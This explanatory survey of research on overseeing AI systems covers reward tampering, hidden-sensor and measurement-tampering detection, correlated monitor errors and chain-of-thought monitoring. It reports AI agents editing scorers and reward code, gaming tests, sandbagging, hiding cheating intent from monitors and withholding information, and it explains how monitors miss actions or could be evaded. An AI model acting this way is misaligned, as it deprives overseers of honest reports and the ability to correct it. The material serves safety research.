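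5. Training makes the queried action more or less likely according to the score it received.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores 0 but which adds 10 to whatever score comes back. Under ordinary training, work earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, if the agent at first chooses each action half the time, tampering adds 10 to the scores for half of all queries, regardless of which action they are about. Queries about work then average 1 + 5 = 6 and queries about tampering average 0 + 5 = 5, so work keeps the 1-point lead the supervisor intended.

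The proof generalises this. Write d for the supervisor's honest score of the query k, c for the corruption, and g(k) for the change to the policy that makes k more likely. The average training step is

E[(d + c) × g(k)] = E[d × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

where E means the average over the agent's random choices. The corruption splits off into a separate term because the agent drew the two actions independently. That term is zero because g(k), averaged over the policy's own choices, is zero: the probabilities must always add up to one, so the pushes towards different actions cancel. The remaining term is the step that training would have taken on honest scores.

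Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected few apples. An agent trained on approval of its own actions tampered in 18%, and the decoupled version of that agent in 6%. An agent trained on rewards it could not touch also had a 6% rate, but it disturbed the blocks only in passing. For a second learning algorithm, decoupling cut the rate from 26% to 12%. When the researchers trained an ordinary agent with penalties from a tampering detector, it eventually learned to evade the detector and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

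The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions specifically raise the scores for queries about those same actions. For example, an assistant could persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good. They also assume that the supervisor's uncorrupted scores are accurate. In the experiment, a neural network already trained on the task provided the scores. A human supervisor might judge much less well, especially when scoring actions that nobody carried out.

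### When a helpful assistant hides information

An assistant with exactly the same goals as its user may still have reason to interfere with what the user sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward. Only the human knows at the start what that reward depends on, and each sees only part of the situation. An action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the human strictly more information.

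In one game, a person asks a computer for the available versions of a software package and then installs one. Some versions are incompatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones but cannot tell the person. It can remove entries from the list before the person sees it, so its best option is to hide the incompatible versions. Every optimal pair of strategies in this game requires this interference, even though the person takes the list at face value.

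Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interfering action. The same holds if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages with no downside, since it could then show the full list and add a note about compatibility. Real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist even where an assistant can send text. This favours giving a monitored system somewhere to add comments, so that it has less reason to edit the record.

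The shortened list is in one sense more informative than the full one, because a person who knows the assistant's rule can infer from it which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference is judged by what a human who knows the assistant's whole strategy can infer, there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids it. They also show that such a human can keep calibrated beliefs about the world, although interference may make those beliefs less certain. Overseers usually do not know the system's strategy, because they monitor it to find out how it behaves.

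Human error can also give an assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, leaving its expected value at 4. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of imperfect choice in which people err more often when the options are closer in value. With the summary, the expected gap is 4, and the user chooses correctly about 98% of the time, for an average gain of 3.93. With the manual, the user chooses correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an average of 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

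These games are small and artificial, and they do not measure how often real assistants would behave this way. But they show that an independent channel is needed even when an assistant means well. If an assistant removed log entries because it judged them confusing, an auditor would lose the same evidence as if the assistant had removed them to deceive.

### A good reading with the wrong cause

Overseers could do without some outside sensors if an AI system reliably reported what it knew. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu that introduced the vault and the diamond, explains why it is difficult to train a system to do this. The vault's AI contains a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show after each plan. The overseers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.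 They train the reporter on cases where people know the right answer.

Two different reporters would get all those cases right. One answers from what the predictor has inferred about the room, and the other reports what a person watching the camera would believe. They disagree only when a plan would fool the person, and in those cases the overseers cannot supply a correct answer to train on. The report describes a series of training methods meant to favour the first reporter and a way each could fail. It judges methods by their worst case, so a counterexample shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

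A real diamond and a doctored camera can produce the same picture, but they do so by different mechanisms. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has looked for a solution based on this difference. If software could tell the two mechanisms apart inside the predictor, overseers could reject the doctored picture. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, which Christiano wrote in 2022, uses prime numbers to explore whether this is always possible.

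Fermat's test is a quick check of whether a number n is prime. It picks a random whole number a smaller than n, raises a to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail. With n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 is not prime. But some numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560.

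A pass in Fermat's test corresponds to a good sensor reading, a prime to a real diamond, and a Carmichael number to a doctored camera. The test seldom misleads on numbers chosen at random, but it can when someone searches for a passing number with a property that is rare among primes. In an extreme case, no prime has the property. For example, no multiple of 17 above 100 is prime, so a search for one that always passes returns a Carmichael number such as 561. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with good readings may find mostly plans that falsify the readings if plans that actually do the task are very rare.

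Mathematicians can now tell the two kinds of number apart quickly. One better test is to look for numbers whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For a prime n, the only such numbers below n are 1 and n − 1. For 561, another is 67, since 67 × 67 = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. But people knew Fermat's test long before they had fast tests that avoid its errors, and it doesn't lead to a better test in any obvious way. ARC worries that training might likewise produce a predictor that uses both mechanisms without producing anything that can tell them apart.

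Christiano knew of an efficient way to distinguish every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms he was aware of, including primes and Carmichael numbers. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim is very broad, and nobody had yet defined "distinct mechanism" well enough to prove or refute it. If it is false, reading the system's internals would not always help either, because there might be no efficient check for tampering, even if people understood the rest of the computation well.

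### Hardened and held-out sensors

As an alternative, ARC considers hardening the sensors until tampering with them is more difficult than doing the task. A system that looks for the easiest way to get a good reading would then do the task. Tampering has to be more difficult than each task the system is given. A camera housing that takes a week to defeat may be enough when guarding the diamond takes an hour, but not when the task is a research problem that might take years.

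Christiano lists some advantages that defenders have. They can install many redundant sensors, hire people to attack them, and use other AI systems to find weaknesses. They can also review recorded actions and readings and reject anything suspicious, which is easier than building a sensor that is always right. They can watch for plans in which the system builds another agent to do the tampering.

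He also gives two reasons to distrust the approach. First, a sensor reading may in practice mean whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, and a system that took control of the data centre could rewrite all the evidence at once. Second, the most capable systems would still have every reason to tamper. Only the defenders' physical advantage would hold them back, and a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could remove it. Repeated hardening could hide this danger, because systems might behave well for a long time and then fail suddenly once tampering became feasible.

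A weaker version would harden the sensors only enough to prevent accidental corruption. A system could then corrupt them only on purpose, and overseers might detect that intent in the part of the system that proposes plans, even if the predictor could not distinguish tampering from a good outcome. Christiano considers detecting that intent the main obstacle, since the planner might also propose successful plans without making that distinction.

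Another proposal, mentioned earlier, is to hold some sensors out of training and show their readings only to the human judges. The objection is that a capable system can infer that the sensors exist, and a reporter that imitates human beliefs could then learn to imitate a judge who also sees those readings.

Inferring that a sensor exists does not give an AI system the means to falsify its readings, so a hidden scale that the AI discovers is still as hard to fool as a visible one. Overseers can also choose the sensors' positions at random after training, so that nothing the AI learned earlier indicates where they are. Suppose each hidden sensor is equally likely to be in any of 20 places, and a plan produces false appearances in 15 of them. One sensor would miss the deception 75% of the time, but three sensors placed independently would all miss it only about 42% of the time. If the AI searches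 for the sensors first, other channels may detect the search.

None of these replies is a guarantee. Random placement doesn't help against a plan that falsifies the readings at all 20 places or on the computer that collects them. Hidden sensors also become less useful the more they are used. If the AI is trained on the judges' approval, and the judges look at the hidden sensors before deciding, those readings influence training. Sensors that the overseers use only to check finished systems keep more of their value, but they lose some each time the overseers discard a system that failed the check and train another.

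### Whether advanced AI can be monitored at all

In *On Monitorability of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the more general argument that people cannot monitor advanced AI systems accurately enough to foresee some of their capabilities, because people can predict, explain and understand such systems only to a limited extent. Rice's theorem, a related mathematical result from the 1950s, shows that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

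Rice's theorem rules out a perfect, universal inspector that works from the code alone. It does not rule out proofs about a particular program, or an inspector that sometimes returns "don't know". Overseers could refuse to run any program the inspector cannot clear, though they would then reject many harmless ones. The theorem also concerns what a program would do with unlimited time and memory. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but an operator can set a timer and switch off a program that is still running after an hour.

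Yampolskiy's argument that people cannot predict what a more capable system will do is harder to dismiss. A chess amateur cannot always predict a champion's next move, because an amateur who could would play as well as the champion. But the amateur can write down each move and check that it is legal. Similarly, an independent channel such as the mail gateway can record every email an AI system sends, and hold some back, without predicting any of them. Such monitoring helps little if the first sign of a new capability is the harm it causes, or if the overseers can't recognise a recorded action as harmful. His argument is a strong objection to plans that depend on advance warning, but a much weaker one to recording and limiting what a system does.

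### From proofs to real systems

Readings alone can never verify the assumptions behind the positive results because, as the mirror-world argument shows, a set of sound channels and a set of consistently corrupted ones can produce identical data. As with the thermometers, evidence that at most q channels are corrupt, or that one of them is safe, has to come from outside the readings, such as from a trusted team's attempt to falsify the readings. Once overseers have that evidence, they can use the proofs to determine how much they can conclude from it.

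Proofs about incentives show what a training method rewards, but they do not determine what a trained neural network will do in a situation unlike its training. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether a system trained with well-designed checks that prevented tampering could still tend to tamper afterward. A developer who uses decoupled approval therefore still has to measure how often the finished system tampers, using a channel the system has not corrupted.

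Theory can settle some design questions before anyone builds a monitoring system. For example, if every report about an action passes through the system that took it, better statistical analysis cannot make up for the lack of an independent source.

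## Experiments with redundant measurements and redundant monitors

Extra measurements and monitors help only if they do not all fail together. Researchers have tested for such shared failures by giving detectors several measurements of the same outcome, letting agents edit the code that scores them, and counting how often separately built programs and AI models make the same mistake.

### Good readings without the outcome

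If an attacker shifts two meters by the same amount, they still agree, so a check for disagreement misses the attack. "Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering", in which Roger and colleagues represented the vault as short programs, was the first systematic attempt to catch such cases with language models. Each example in its four datasets is a text with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

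| Dataset | Measurements | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Greatest shine, greatest hardness, printed description | The diamond is gone, but all three readings indicate a diamond |
| Generated stories | An auditor looks at the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions | An AI in the story misses its profit target, but all three checks find the money |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | The rule that adds these features did not apply, but other rules added similar ones |
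| Function correctness | Five to ten test cases for a short program | The program passes every test but is wrong |

One program in the last dataset should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes both of its test cases, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, and would pass ten more like them, because doubling gives the right answer whenever the two numbers are equal. A single test of 1 + 2 would expose the error.

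Part of each dataset is a trusted set of simple examples whose measurements people can be sure nobody has tampered with. In the function dataset, these are programs of four lines or fewer. For the remaining, untrusted examples, the detector gets the text and the measurements but not the true outcome. The researchers used the true outcomes to score the detectors and to train a comparison detector, whose score indicates roughly how well the others could have done. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

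Most of the techniques start from a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. To predict all three readings of the vault, the model may first have to compute whether the diamond is there, and a probe might read that intermediate result from its activations. But the activations also contain the model's prediction that the readings will look good, and a probe trained on the trusted set could learn to read either signal, as the vault's reporter could.

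The technique that did best on two of the datasets uses examples of failed tampering. If code fakes the shine but not the hardness, the measurements disagree, which happened in 15% of the vault's untrusted examples. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted ones, then applied it to examples where every measurement was positive. This works if the model's internal representations of successful and failed tampering are similar.

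Another probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. A third method deletes from the activations whatever indicates that all the measurements are good, then trains a probe on what is left. The last, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model itself but leaves out some untrusted examples when the model learns the overall verdict, so that it has less opportunity to learn that tampering can produce a good verdict.

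No technique worked on every dataset. In the vault, four techniques beat the simple baselines of training a detector on the trusted set alone or relying on how confidently the model predicted good readings. According to the paper's results section, these four fell well short of the comparison detector, but its summary table shows them close to it. On the stories, the botched-tampering probe did best but was still far below the comparison detector, which was almost perfect. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they rated fake positives above real ones. The botched-tampering probe also did best on text properties, though again it fell some way short of what was possible. On function correctness, the dataset closest to ordinary work, no technique improved significantly on the baselines. The models there were poor even at predicting the test results, so this may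 reflect weak models as much as weak techniques.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, later reported competitive results on the benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. Their method trains a model to find multiple rules that fit the trusted examples but disagree on other examples.

### What staged tampering leaves out

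The tampering in these datasets is staged, so the researchers chose how often it occurs. People wrote the templates for the vault's code. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote the stories, predicted what the auditor would find and supplied the supposed truth about the money. Among the vault's untrusted training examples, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real ones, so one in five sets of three good readings is false. In the stories, nearly half are false. Neither figure estimates how often three good readings would be false for a working AI system.

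Nothing in the datasets was trying to get past the detector, unlike the agent that learned to do so when Uesato and colleagues penalised it for tampering. Roger and colleagues also expect that an AI system trained to avoid inconsistent measurements would produce few botched attempts at tampering, and their best technique needs such attempts as training data. They suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a separate copy of the system with weaker penalties so that it produces some.

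A benchmark can show that a detector fails, as the function dataset does. A high score is weaker evidence that the detector works, because the detector may have learned some regularity in the templates.

### Whether good measurements exist at all

Roger and colleagues argue that a reliable tampering detector would let people oversee AI systems on many tasks they could not otherwise judge. For example, an AI running a power plant could report success by buying electricity and reselling it, or by hacking the meters, but several instruments could record either event. The detector would then only have to establish that the AI had not tampered with those instruments. The researchers accept that this approach covers only short-term outcomes that are clear to people and affordable to measure. If people could recognise good safety research only once it was finished, an AI assigned to that research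 might deliberately do poor work without tampering with anything.

One objection is that this exception covers most of what matters, because nobody may be able to build measurements that are both robust and redundant for many of the important tasks people want very capable systems to do. The detector would then have nothing to protect. Another objection is that instruments cover only a small part of the world. The power plant's AI might act far outside the plant, for instance to prevent anyone from shutting it down. If this took a long series of steps, some would probably have effects close enough for the instruments to register, but if the AI could escape in a few steps, the instruments might register nothing until too late.

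Much of this disagreement arises because people have different tasks in mind. Electricity, money and inventory leave traces in several places that different parties control. For a research result or a piece of legal advice, the only measurement is often a reader's opinion, and asking five readers does not help much if the same argument can mislead all of them.

### Scores within an agent's reach

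In other experiments, the AI system does the tampering itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to editing a checklist of its own work. They then gave it a task with access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model changed the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also altered tests that could have revealed the change. A model without this training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. The experiment showed that minor gaming can generalise to tampering, but because the training was designed to encourage gaming, the results do not show how often ordinary models tamper.

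*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested which kinds of cheating two protections would prevent. Agents had to improve a program that assessed credit risk, classified pictures or judged the sentiment of film reviews. Each agent worked in a folder that held the scoring program and the held-out test data, so it could cheat by changing the scorer or by letting its program learn from the test answers. The researchers could block each route separately. They protected the scorer by calculating the score with a clean copy outside the folder, and protected the test data by preventing the training program from reading it.

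A scripted attacker tried both to change the scorer and to access the test data. With neither locked, it succeeded in every run. With only the scorer locked, it still accessed the test data every time, and with only the test data locked, it still changed the scorer every time. With both locked, it never succeeded.

Agents that were not told to cheat edited the scorer in half of their runs and never touched the test data. Locking the scorer necessarily reduced compromised scores to zero, because the agent's version no longer determined the score. The lock increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. For agents that changed nothing, both locks together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the active agents' repeated evaluations, each of which needed a trusted calculation.

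The finding that half of the runs involved tampering is weak evidence about today's AI systems. The models were TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, both small and old, and such models may rewrite a scoring file out of confusion. The rate was also exactly half for both models, and each ran equally often with two agent designs, so the figure could mean that one design always edited the scorer and the other never did. The results for the locks are likely to apply better to current systems because they do not depend on how often agents tamper.

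*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on office-style work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. The shortcuts included changing the evaluation code, reading answers left near the task and skipping required steps. A grader outside the agent's sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) recalculated the results on hidden data. A separate program searched a log of the agent's commands and file accesses for shortcuts.

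The agents took a shortcut in 6.5% of runs on average. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded shortcuts. Hardening the environment, mainly by protecting the evaluation files and showing the agent fewer of them, reduced the average to 0.8%. Task completion fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman describes the original set-up as normal practice for public benchmarks, so most developers had not adopted these protections.

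The grader and the log caught different problems because they record different facts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a list of the answers among the grader's files and copied it. The copied answers were correct, so the grader accepted them, and only the log revealed the shortcut. A second grader recalculating the same answers would have accepted them too. In other runs, an agent invented results that passed a superficial check, and recalculation on hidden data exposed them.

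A hidden check may also change how the agent behaves. Shortcuts became much more common once a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first graded on data the agent could not see. Thaman suggests that agents take shortcuts when they cannot check their own work. Making the honest work harder, while leaving the available shortcuts the same, also increased the rate for every model, so a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones. The two models with no recorded shortcuts rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, though neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

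Later tests with newer models found more reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents small machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut, and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that drew attention to the result's validity reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every coding model tested attempted to hack its reward, even in a hardened environment. The *BAITBENCH* rate is not comparable with Thaman's, because *BAITBENCH* put a shortcut in every task and Thaman added none. But the small effect of prompting supports protecting the score over asking an agent not to tamper with it.

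### A second record

Protecting the score does not help if the evidence is false before it reaches the scorer. An agent's harness is the software that runs the model, carries out its commands and records the results. In an experiment in *Hearsay* (2026), a modified harness changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before the model or the record received it. The model had no reason to report a failure, and a seal on the record would have shown only that nobody changed the false entry afterwards. A second record made outside the harness exposed the falsification in all 11 cases measured.

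The second record worked because it came from a different point in the process. The experiment was small and tested only one known kind of falsification, so the perfect result doesn't show how such a record would perform against an adversary who knew about it.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the versions vote on each output. Engineers once hoped the versions would fail independently, in which case a majority should almost never fail on the same input.

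John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

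The students had not copied from one another, but several made the same mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. One such mistake was assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not safe with a computer's limited precision. Eckhardt and Lee had shown mathematically in 1985 that programs can tend to fail on the same inputs even without shared code or training, because failures cluster on certain inputs if those inputs are harder for everyone.

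Voting can still make a system more reliable when failures are correlated, but the experiment showed that multiplying the separate failure rates is not a valid way to calculate that reliability. The experiment used only one problem and student programmers, so the factor of ten can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

### Models that make the same mistakes

AI monitors have much in common because developers train most large language models on overlapping collections of text, with similar methods and sometimes on one another's output. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the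 same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

Simply counting how often two models agree would exaggerate their similarity, since two good models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their adjusted score is 0.5.

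In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this score to include which wrong answers the models favour and how much probability they assign to them. They found that a model judging others gives higher marks to models that resemble it, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that a weak model's labels improve a stronger model more when the two differ in what they know. Across many models, errors became more similar as capability increased.

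This weakens the case for using one company's model to monitor another's. Choosing a different supplier removes some shared weaknesses, but the trend suggests that it will remove fewer as models improve. However, these results come mostly from test questions with known answers. Only a test on monitoring can show whether two monitors that give the same wrong answer in a chemistry quiz also overlook the same sabotage in a log.

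### How often two monitors miss the same action

The cost of correlated errors is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two monitors misses a harmful action with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The probability that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises this to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. The second monitor then catches only 45% of the harmful actions the first one missed, compared with 90% of all harmful actions.

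| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 0.80% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between two monitors' misses raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the monitors are better. Compared with independent misses, a correlation of 0.5 makes a joint miss 5.5 times as likely for the weaker pair and about 50 times as likely for the better pair. An overseer who estimates the joint rate by multiplying two small miss rates may therefore underestimate it by the largest factor for the monitors that look best.

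Adding more monitors of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose that 5% of harmful actions leave no trace in a log, and that each monitor reading the log independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each monitor then misses 10% of harmful actions overall. Two monitors miss 5.3%, three miss 5.0%, and adding more cannot reduce the rate below 5%. Adding a worse monitor to the first two, one that misses 20% of harmful actions but reads a separate channel and errs independently of them, would reduce the rate from 5.3% to about 1.1%.

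Adding a second monitor also raises the false alarm rate if either monitor can raise an alarm on its own. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and their false alarms are independent, the pair will flag nearly 2%. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would let through any action that either monitor missed.

Overseers can estimate the correlation by running both monitors on the same set of staged harmful actions. In a thousand such actions, two monitors that each miss 10% should both miss about 10 if their misses are independent and about 55 if the correlation is 0.5. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. Testing monitors that each miss 1% takes a much larger set, because even at a correlation of 0.5, both would miss only about five of a thousand actions.

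Such an estimate applies only to the kinds of action in the staged set. If a monitored system could tell which actions both monitors miss and chose only those, the joint miss rate would be close to 100%, however low the correlation was on the staged actions. To approximate that case, the people who stage the actions have to try to get past both monitors at once.

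## Experiments on reading a model's chain of thought

An agent that fails a test on purpose may leave the same action log as one that could not do the task, and in that case adding monitors that read the log will not help tell them apart. The chain of thought may show the difference, because models often write there what they are trying to do and why. This makes it the most informative channel but also the least independent, because the monitored model writes all of it.

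### Reasoning that a task forces a model to write

Most leading AI models are transformers, neural networks that pass information through a stack of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Leading models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Each layer works from the results of the layers before it, so a model can complete only a limited number of successive steps before it produces a token. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue.

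*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bases a measure on this argument. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. If a model with 100 layers writes 50 tokens, its opaque serial depth is only about 100 layers, because people can read each token. If the model could carry its internal numbers from one token to the next without turning them into text, the depth could reach 5,000 layers (50 × 100).

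Reasoning that a model must write out to complete a task is harder to fake than reasoning it could leave out. Suppose an agent plans to move money through ten accounts, and the balance after each transfer depends on the one before. If the calculation is too long to do without writing, the agent has to record some of the balances, and a false balance would make every later step wrong. The agent might also write why it is moving the money, but it could omit that reason or give a false one and still get the balances right.

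Even when a task requires a model to reason in its chain of thought, the model might conceal that reasoning within ordinary-looking text, which researchers call steganography. Some harmful acts also need very little reasoning. A model that knows the answer to a multiple-choice question can pick a wrong one without writing out any reasoning.

### Penalising bad thoughts

Concern about training pressure on the chain of thought goes back to an experiment that OpenAI published in March 2025. An agent had to complete partly written software so that it passed all its automated tests. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the agent's reasoning and actions to look for cheating. It was very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests, and much better than a monitor given only actions and outputs. During training, the agent discovered two ways to cheat that affected nearly all of its training environments.

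The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that the agent lost reward for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under this training feedback, the agent learned to stop stating the intention but continued to cheat. It could avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by not mentioning it, and it lost less reward by not mentioning it.

Keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward may not be enough to ensure that a model's reasoning matches its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models in a coding environment with known loopholes and asked them not to use the loopholes, but the models learned to use them anyway. In one run, the researchers added a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. That model's reasoning did not match its actions, while the reasoning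 of a model trained without the penalty did. Nobody graded the reasoning in either run. The penalty might have discouraged the model from writing down a plan to cheat because such text would be unusual, but a comparison of two runs is too small to establish this.

### Measuring monitorability

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a second model reads a record of an agent's work and answers a question about it. The 13 evaluations are of three types:

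- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work. The monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- In an outcome test, researchers can reliably measure some property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict that property.

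The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

OpenAI found that the chain of thought gave monitors much more information than actions and outputs alone in almost every setting. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability did not fall much during two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs might reduce it. Results varied by subject, and monitors did very poorly on a set of tasks about whether a model was trying to please the user.

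OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". It trained each size only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In a separate test, researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". The reasoning the models wrote before replying was more useful for monitoring than the replies.

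In October 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of agent runs on software and research tasks. Human reviewers checked 2,690 of these, so METR could compare a monitor's verdicts with theirs. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs when METR allowed them to flag 5% of the harmless ones.

Access to the reasoning made a large difference for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) but little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because an agent that cheats on a coding task leaves the cheat in its code, whereas much sandbagging leaves no trace in the output. Overseers therefore depend more on the chain of thought to detect sandbagging.

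The sandbagging results are also less realistic than the reward hacking results. METR found 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking but had to instruct Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model often wrote that the user had told it to sabotage the task, so METR had another model edit out those remarks. The edited transcripts often still contained an explicit plan to fail. Making the reasoning shorter, vaguer or multilingual had little effect on the monitors' results, but METR warns that some sandbagging probably cannot be detected from transcripts.

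### When graders saw the reasoning

Many developers use AI models called graders to score an agent's work during training. If a grader can see the chain of thought, it may reward reasoning that looks good, as in the 2025 experiment, even if nobody intends it to. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, criticised Anthropic for this mistake and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it.

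OpenAI built a system to detect accidental grading of a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It ran the system on past training and found that graders had received the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's account. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the comparable figure for three models was 8%.

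OpenAI offered two main reasons to think the mistake did little damage. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that did not, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the mistake and found no difference in the monitorability score.

Redwood Research judged that this removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have raised. Part of the remaining concern is that a small effect on the grader could matter in a very large training run. Two graders that never see the reasoning but have slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of cases, so a change in 1% of verdicts would be hard to detect.

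Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, which were 1.5% of all attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. The grader would then penalize 15 in every million attempts. The model might still learn never to mention the goal, and its monitorability score would not change if none of the tests covered such goals. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%. It also noted that a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively would not find the published evidence convincing.

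The episode shows how hard it is to know whether a channel has stayed out of training. OpenAI had tried to protect the chain of thought, and outside experts believed it had succeeded, but both were relying on a procedure that had failed. Even with a perfect procedure, training could still affect the chain of thought indirectly. Redwood points out that developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, which can pass on habits of reasoning, and that rewarding answers that look good can also change the reasoning before them.

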